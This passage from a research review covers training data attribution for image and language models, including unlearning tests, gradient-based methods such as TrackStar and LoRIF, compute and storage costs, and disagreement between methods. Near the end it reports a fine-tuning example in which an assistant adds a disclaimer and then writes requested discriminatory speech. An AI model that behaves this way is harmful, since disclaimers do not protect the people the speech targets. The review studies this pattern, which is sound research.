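The two earlier methods also unlearn the output, but they did worse than simply comparing images on every collection. AbU tended to pick the same training images for unrelated pictures. On average, its lists for two different pictures shared between 26 and 40 percent of their images, compared with 2 percent by chance. Retraining was the only way to see how much worse these methods were than MUCS.

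Each list held a fiftieth of the data, so the result supports claims about large groups of images but not about any single image in a list. The researchers removed all the lists together, so part of the change in one picture may be due to images removed for the other 19 pictures.

#### Different methods, different lists

Serrà and colleagues then compared the lists that different methods produced for the same pictures of artworks. Almost no two methods shared more than 35 percent of their images. D-TRAK and DAS, which are closely related, shared 61 percent, and MUCS and D-TRAK shared 36 percent. MUCS and DAS shared 32.5 percent, although both did well in the retraining test.

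Each method may be finding a different part of the right list of images. Combining the methods' rankings raised the score on COCO from 0.757 to 0.801, which fits this explanation, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.834. There may also be no single right list. If thousands of similar images support a generated picture, removing any one of several groups of 1,000 could change it.

MUCS is also slow because it has to check every training image for every output. This took between 23 and 57 minutes per picture on one high-end graphics processor, even though the training collections were tiny compared with those behind commercial generators.

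#### Language models

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text. The method trains one copy of a language model for ten steps towards a generated text and another for ten steps away from it, then scores each training passage by how much its loss differs between the two copies. Comparing the copies helps because the curvature errors that affect each one tend to cancel out. In one test, the model took one extra training step on the three highest-ranked passages. The probability of the generated text changed by 101% when both copies were used to rank the passages, compared with 83% using only the copy trained away from the text and 23% using only the copy trained towards it.

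The experiments used small GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts or 2 million tokens of old books. On Wikipedia, the method's top ten passages changed the probability of the text by 78 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for keyword search and 9 percent for random passages. Keyword search was better at finding the single most influential passage.

The test has two weaknesses as evidence of origin. It measures the effect of training the model on a passage once more, which differs from the effect of never having trained on it. It also counts a fall in probability the same as a rise, so a passage that makes the text less likely can rank as highly as one that makes it more likely. Berdoz and colleagues retrained without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, and removing the passages their method chose raised the loss on the generated text more than removing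 those the other methods chose. But they checked this on only four generated texts, all from the model trained on books.

### Unlearning whole groups

Many claims concern groups of training data, such as everything in one artistic style, and there are often few enough groups to unlearn each of them. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), also from Sony, starts with one model trained on all the data and makes a copy for each group, with that group unlearned. A group's score for a generated picture is how much a standard lower bound on the picture's log probability drops from the original model to that group's copy.

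A test on CIFAR-10 compared GUDA with ten models retrained from scratch, each without one of the ten classes. GUDA agreed with retraining on the most influential class for 72.7 percent of 2,048 generated pictures, compared with 66.2 percent for CLIP similarity and 71.6 percent for DAS. GUDA took about 2 hours, and retraining took 208. Replacing GUDA's unlearning method with another common one reduced agreement to 61.9 percent.

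For artistic styles, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures in 60 styles and tested 16 of them. GUDA's top style matched retraining's for 45.6 percent of the pictures, compared with 33.8 percent for CLIP and about 6 percent for guessing. Agreement on the full ranking of groups was weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.27 for the classes and 0.24 for the styles.

To unlearn a style, GUDA trains a copy of the model to respond to a description of that style as the original would respond to a description of another style. Choosing the substitute means guessing what a model without the first style would paint. For the comparison models, Murata and colleagues retrained only the fine-tuning stage. Stable Diffusion had already trained on a vast number of web images, which very likely included Cubist paintings and cartoons. Leaving Cubism out of the fine-tuning therefore can't show what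 the model would do if it had never seen any Cubist paintings.

Even with full retraining, the most influential group can depend on how one measures influence. Murata and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a more direct estimate of each picture's probability. On the same retrained models, the two measures gave the same most influential class for only 68 percent of the pictures. GUDA's agreement with retraining fell from 72.7 to 64.5 percent under the new measure.

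A developer could use group unlearning to narrow down which collections to test by retraining, and could retrain without a few groups to measure how often unlearning gets the answer right. That error rate would apply only to groups of similar size and kind. Murata and colleagues assume groups that don't overlap, and their scores need not add up, so a developer can't simply use the scores to divide a payment among styles. Results for a style that makes up a sixtieth of a fine-tuning set also don't establish how well unlearning would work for one novelist among millions of authors in a pretraining collection.

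## How reliable attribution is at frontier scale

Researchers measure the accuracy of attribution methods on models small enough to retrain. In the STRIDE experiments, the largest such model had 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B is about 50 times as large and was trained on about 800 times as much text. Attribution has been run on models with as many as 70 billion parameters, which shows that the calculation can be completed at that size, but it is much harder to establish whether the scores are right.

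### Large runs and their cost

TrackStar, from 2024, compares a compressed gradient of each training passage with a compressed gradient of the output, much as TRAK does. It adds corrections that its developers found critical at scale, including one for the optimizer and one that gives all gradients the same magnitude. They searched all of the more than 160 billion tokens used to pretrain a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues had searched only samples of pretraining data.

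In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored 3.8 million examples from the fine-tuning data of Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning data is a tiny part of what such a model is trained on. They also ran LoGRA, an older method that compresses gradients similarly but stores far more per example.

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied TrackStar to OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to learn which kinds of writing support its reasoning about people. They scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in the model's pretraining data.

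OLMoTrace searches the full training data of the OLMo models, trillions of tokens, for runs of words that also appear in an answer. It doesn't use the model's weights, so it works the same way at any model size. It is the easiest of these tools to trust because anyone can compare the answer with the matching training text, but it measures only resemblance.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | Text searched | Share of the training data | Reported cost |
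|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 8 billion | Over 160 billion tokens | All the pretraining text | One gradient for every passage |
| LoGRA | 70 billion | 3.8 million examples | Fine-tuning data only | About 180 hours on two GPUs, 1,815 GiB of storage |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million examples | Fine-tuning data only | About 200 hours on two GPUs, 1,335 GiB of storage |
| OLMo 3 study | 7 billion | 10.5 billion tokens | 0.45 percent of documents | About 37,000 GPU-hours, of which 20,000 went on the documents' gradients |
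| OLMoTrace | Any | Trillions of tokens | All of it | A few seconds per answer |

At the rate of the OLMo 3 study, computing gradients for all 1.26 billion documents would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). But Li and colleagues needed only about 400 GPU-hours for 3.8 million examples, with a model ten times the size, so the compute required depends heavily on how researchers set up the calculation.

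Storage is the other expense. A layer's gradient is a table with a column for each input and a row for each output. One GPT-2 layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Shrinking each side fourfold leaves a table of 192 by 768, or 147,456 numbers, for every training example. LoRIF approximates that table as one column multiplied by one row:

$$\tilde{G}_i \approx u_i v_i^\top$$

The column and row together have only 960 numbers. LoRIF also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature matrix, which would otherwise take more than 80 gigabytes for this layer.

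On GPT-2, the researchers could check the results by retraining on random halves of the data. The accuracy column gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

| Method | Accuracy (LDS) | Storage | Time to score 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF, small index | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium index | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium index | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 seconds |
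| LoGRA, large index | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

EK-FAC stores little because it recalculates the gradients for each batch of outputs. The training text was about 119 million tokens, or roughly half a gigabyte, so the large indexes are about a thousand times bigger than the text. At the same rate, an index of Llama's 15 trillion tokens would take about half a petabyte at the lowest accuracy in the table and about 70 petabytes at LoRIF's highest. These estimates are based on gradients from GPT-2, a tiny model. Anyone indexing a large model's pretraining data will be strongly tempted to use the settings that need less storage.

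### Nothing to compare the scores with

To check a source's attribution score, researchers need to know how the model would have behaved without that source. If 10,000 authors asked a developer what their books had contributed, the developer would need 10,000 more training runs, and many times that number to average out random variation between runs. Researchers therefore check their methods on small models and assume that the accuracy carries over to large ones.

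Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and picked 50 at random before calculating any scores. They trained one model on all the passages and 50 others, each without a different one of the chosen passages. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within each repetition, the models started from the same weights and saw the remaining passages in the same order, which removes much of the noise that usually hides the small effect of leaving out one passage.

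For each of 487 test passages, the researchers then ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by predicted effect. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. By the same bell-curve reasoning as for the LDS, LoRIF would put two removed passages in the right order about 64 percent of the time, and LoGRA about 62 percent. Fifty repetitions may not have removed all the noise, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

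These results show that the formula detects real effects of single passages. But each passage was a thousandth of the data, and the model trained on it three times, whereas one document in OLMo 3's collection is about a billionth of the total.

The effect of removing groups of passages was easier to detect. In another test, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-scoring of 232,585 passages and retrained GPT-2, which then predicted the test text clearly worse. The drop was almost the same whether LoRIF or LoGRA had chosen the passages. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the data improved the model's predictions. They ran this test on only ten outputs.

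For the larger models, Li and colleagues used the *tail-patch* test, which takes less computation. It measures how much the probability of the output rises after one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples. They rely on it where retraining would take too much computation because its results on GPT-2 agreed closely with the LDS. On OLMo 3, the rise was 0.99 percent with LoRIF and 0.55 percent with LoGRA. On Apertus-70B, it was 0.39 percent with LoRIF and 0.18 percent with LoGRA. LoRIF scored higher on both models, which is some reassurance. But the test trains further on the examples instead of removing them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that validation at the scale of pretraining remains to be done.

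Newer methods have the same limitation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (September 2026) also uses GPT-2 and Wikipedia text for its retraining test, with publicly released results from retraining on 100 random halves of the data. Sharing these results saves computing time and makes methods easy to compare, but it may also lead researchers to refine their methods to suit one small model and one kind of text.

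### Scoring regions of the corpus

Matlin and colleagues averaged attribution scores over large regions of the corpus because they judged scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret. They cite earlier findings that these scores ignore interactions between documents, vary in quality between tasks, and can change with the choice of approximation.

A classifier had sorted the web pages and PDFs into 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each region, or all of them in the 17 regions that had fewer, and averaged each region's influence on the answers to four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. The other two are the social-science section and the science and mathematics section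 of MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

If the errors in document scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error about a hundred times smaller. Averaging doesn't remove an error that a whole region shares, such as one caused by the typical length of its documents. Some of the noise may also have been avoidable. Matlin and colleagues compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 256 numbers, whereas Li and colleagues' test of LoGRA on the same model used at least 1,024. On GPT-2, keeping more numbers made the scores considerably more accurate.

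Across the 576 regions, SocialIQA's pattern of influence had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any other test's, while the patterns of the other three tests had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. SocialIQA's highest-scoring region combined the topic "literature" with the format "customer support" and contained mostly short questions and answers about books. It scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA, and about 7 and 6 below average for the two MMLU tests.

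The scores are averages per document, so they compare the influence of typical documents of different kinds. They don't show where most of an ability came from, because a huge region with a small average could contribute more in total. The book club region has only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that the classifier sorted, so its score doesn't show that OLMo 3 learned its social sense mainly from book clubs. The sample also left out code, mathematics collections, scientific preprints and Wikipedia, which didn't fit the web categories. Those are obvious places to look for the sources of answers about science.

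#### The unlearning check

To test the scores, the researchers made the model unlearn 200 documents from one topic, choosing those with the highest influence on a given test. For comparison, they made it unlearn 200 random documents from the same topic. They did this for all 24 topics with three random seeds each. The table shows how much more accuracy the model typically lost when the scores chose the documents:

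| Test | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed clearly on SocialIQA. The evidence that they worked is weak on the science and mathematics questions and absent on the other two tests. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an article from the nonprofit institute that develops OLMo, describes only the SocialIQA result.

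This check is better evidence for the document scores than for the regions. It compares high-scoring documents with others on the same topic, so it doesn't test whether the scores picked the right topics. Unlearning 2,000 random documents from the entire corpus generally reduced the model's accuracy about as much as, or more than, unlearning 2,000 from a single topic. The highest-scoring region for both MMLU tests was on the topic "industrial", which covers mining, farming and manufacturing, but unlearning documents on that topic had little effect on accuracy in either test. All of this evidence also depends on unlearning a document being similar to never training on it, and often it isn't.

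The region scores may still describe something real about OLMo 3. They could help a developer choose which kinds of text to add or remove before training another model and measuring the difference. They don't help an individual author, because a region holds the work of thousands of people.

### Methods that disagree

Without an answer key, if several methods that work in different ways point to the same document, that might be some reason to trust the result. To measure how often this happens, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-comparison models (embeddings), or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and used every method to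 score 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

Methods from different families mostly ranked documents differently. Rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75 percent. Across families, the only pairs above 65 percent were those with one method based on shared words and one based on embeddings. The results were similar for all the models.

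Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the families capture distinct notions of influence, which correctly explains much of the disagreement. Methods based on shared words or embeddings measure resemblance, while gradient methods try to estimate counterfactual dependence. TrackStar's developers likewise found that keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction. Some of the passages TrackStar found never mentioned the fact and only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common.

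Li and colleagues compared resemblance and influence directly on OLMo 3. An AI judge rated the relevance of each method's top-ranked example from 1 to 5, and the tail-patch test measured its effect on the model:

| Method | Relevance of the top example | Tail-patch rise |
|---|---|---|
| Similar internal activity | 2.83 | 0.14 percent |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.55 percent |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99 percent |

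Internal similarity found more relevant examples than LoGRA did, but training on them changed the output much less than training on LoGRA's did. Internal similarity may therefore suit a reader who wants to see supporting text, while LoGRA may suit a developer who wants to change the model's behavior.

#### Disagreement that is error

Attribution methods can disagree even when they are designed to measure the same thing. LoGRA and LoRIF approximate the same formula, yet the judge rated LoGRA's top example for Apertus-70B completely irrelevant 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for LoRIF. When OLMo 3 was asked an abstract algebra question, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF's was a question about matrices. LoRIF keeps more information from each gradient, and most of the strange matches disappeared with it, which suggests that compression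 caused them. An irrelevant-looking document can still influence a model, as the number lists from the owl-loving teacher did.

Schoenegger and Roth's results give another reason for caution about gradient methods. The rankings from simple gradient comparison and influence functions had almost no correlation on average, yet one method's scores could predict well which of two documents the other would rank higher. The researchers conclude that the methods agree about pairs of documents but not about the whole ranking, but their test fits a separate predictor for each output, and that predictor can learn to reverse the order. A high score with an average correlation near zero is therefore possible only if the two methods rank documents in a similar order for some outputs and in roughly the opposite order for others. When the orders are opposite, one method scores a document as contributing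 to an answer and the other scores it as working against that answer. At least one of them must be wrong about the document's effect, and the study didn't retrain any models to find out which.

The choice of method could decide a dispute. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer facing a payment demand could run several methods and report the lowest score for the claimant's book, while a claimant with access to the model could report the highest. Any contract or court order that relies on attribution scores would need to name the method and its settings in advance.

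### What closed models add

The OLMo 3 study was possible because Ai2 publishes the model's weights, training data and intermediate versions. As Ai2 points out, tracing an ability to documents makes sense only if one can confirm that the model trained on them. Outsiders can't do that for most commercial models. They can't calculate gradients without the weights or search training data they don't have. None of the large runs described above used a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies could run such tests on their own models, but outsiders would have little way to check the results.

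Fine-tuning is a second obstacle. Users talk to the fine-tuned model, but an author's book usually entered during pretraining, which produced an earlier version of the weights. An estimate of the book's effect has to pass through both stages:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta_{\text{chat}})^\top\, J\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z;\, \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the weights after pretraining, $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ is the weights after fine-tuning, and $J$ describes how a small change in $\theta_{\text{base}}$ would alter $\theta_{\text{chat}}$. Matlin and colleagues, following Ruis and colleagues, in effect assumed that such a change would pass through fine-tuning unaltered, which removes $J$ from the formula. They then made the pretrained model unlearn documents and tested that model, so they didn't test the assumption.

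The assumption is most plausible when fine-tuning is short and much less plausible after long reinforcement learning, which can amplify a pretraining document's effect through the model's own replies. Calculating $J$ would then require following the whole training run, including the replies the model would have written without the document.

Model-written training data is a third obstacle. Many of the OLMo 3 fine-tuning examples that Li and colleagues searched are worked answers by other models. If the highest-ranked source for a mathematical answer is another model's solution, the trace has found a real cause but not a human author. Tracing that solution to its own sources would require the other model's weights and training data, and a second estimate with its own errors.

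Attribution can still be useful to a developer who has all the data. For OLMo 3, the gradient methods LoRIF and LoGRA both repeatedly ranked the same fine-tuning example first for questions on different sensitive subjects, including verbal abuse and a negligence case. In that example, the assistant noted safety concerns, added a disclaimer and then wrote the discriminatory speech the user had asked for. Comparing the model's internal activity didn't find it. Li and colleagues suggest that OLMo 3 may have learned from it to comply with a disclaimer attached. The gradient methods might also return this example too readily for any sensitive question. The developer could find out by replacing the example's answer with a refusal, repeating the fine-tuning and asking the same questions.

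### Can better methods close the gap?

There are good reasons to expect progress. On OLMo 3, LoRIF nearly matched LoGRA's tail-patch result with a twentieth of the storage and scored examples 22 times as fast. Its compression also doesn't appear to lose more information as models grow. A tenth of the directions in a layer's compressed gradients accounted for 42 to 49 percent of their variation in GPT-2, 36 to 43 percent in OLMo 3, and 53 to 77 percent in Apertus-70B.

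Small models might also stand in for large ones. If a source's influence were similar at every model size, a developer could train hundreds of small models on subsets of the same data, measure the effects and apply the results to its largest model. The evidence for this is mixed. Image generators trained on different photographs can produce nearly the same picture, which suggests that what a network learns depends more on the data than on the network. But Grosse and colleagues found that small and large language models relied on quite different training sequences for the same answer. TrackStar's developers found that with larger models and more training text, the most influential passages were more often those that stated the fact. Both findings suggest that a small model's ranking of sources could be wrong for a large one. A developer could test this by comparing results across several model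 sizes small enough to retrain.

Even a perfect attribution method would show that leaving out a single document usually changes almost nothing. If removing a novel lowered the probability of an answer from 0.300000 to 0.299999, the method would detect the difference, but the novelist still couldn't say that the answer depended on her book in any useful sense. If attribution decay holds for language models as it does for image generators, these effects get smaller as training sets grow.

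Small effects also make it harder to confirm that a method is accurate. One document's share of OLMo 3's data is about 1.2 million times smaller than one passage's share of the data in Li and colleagues' test. If the document's effect were proportionally smaller and training were just as random, detecting it would take about 1.5 trillion times as many training runs. So even a developer that could retrain its model thousands of times could not check most of the scores.

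Better methods would help most with sources that have larger effects, such as the only page about an obscure village, everything by one prolific author, or examples from late in fine-tuning. A developer can also check the scores for fine-tuning data by repeating fine-tuning without a group of examples, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.
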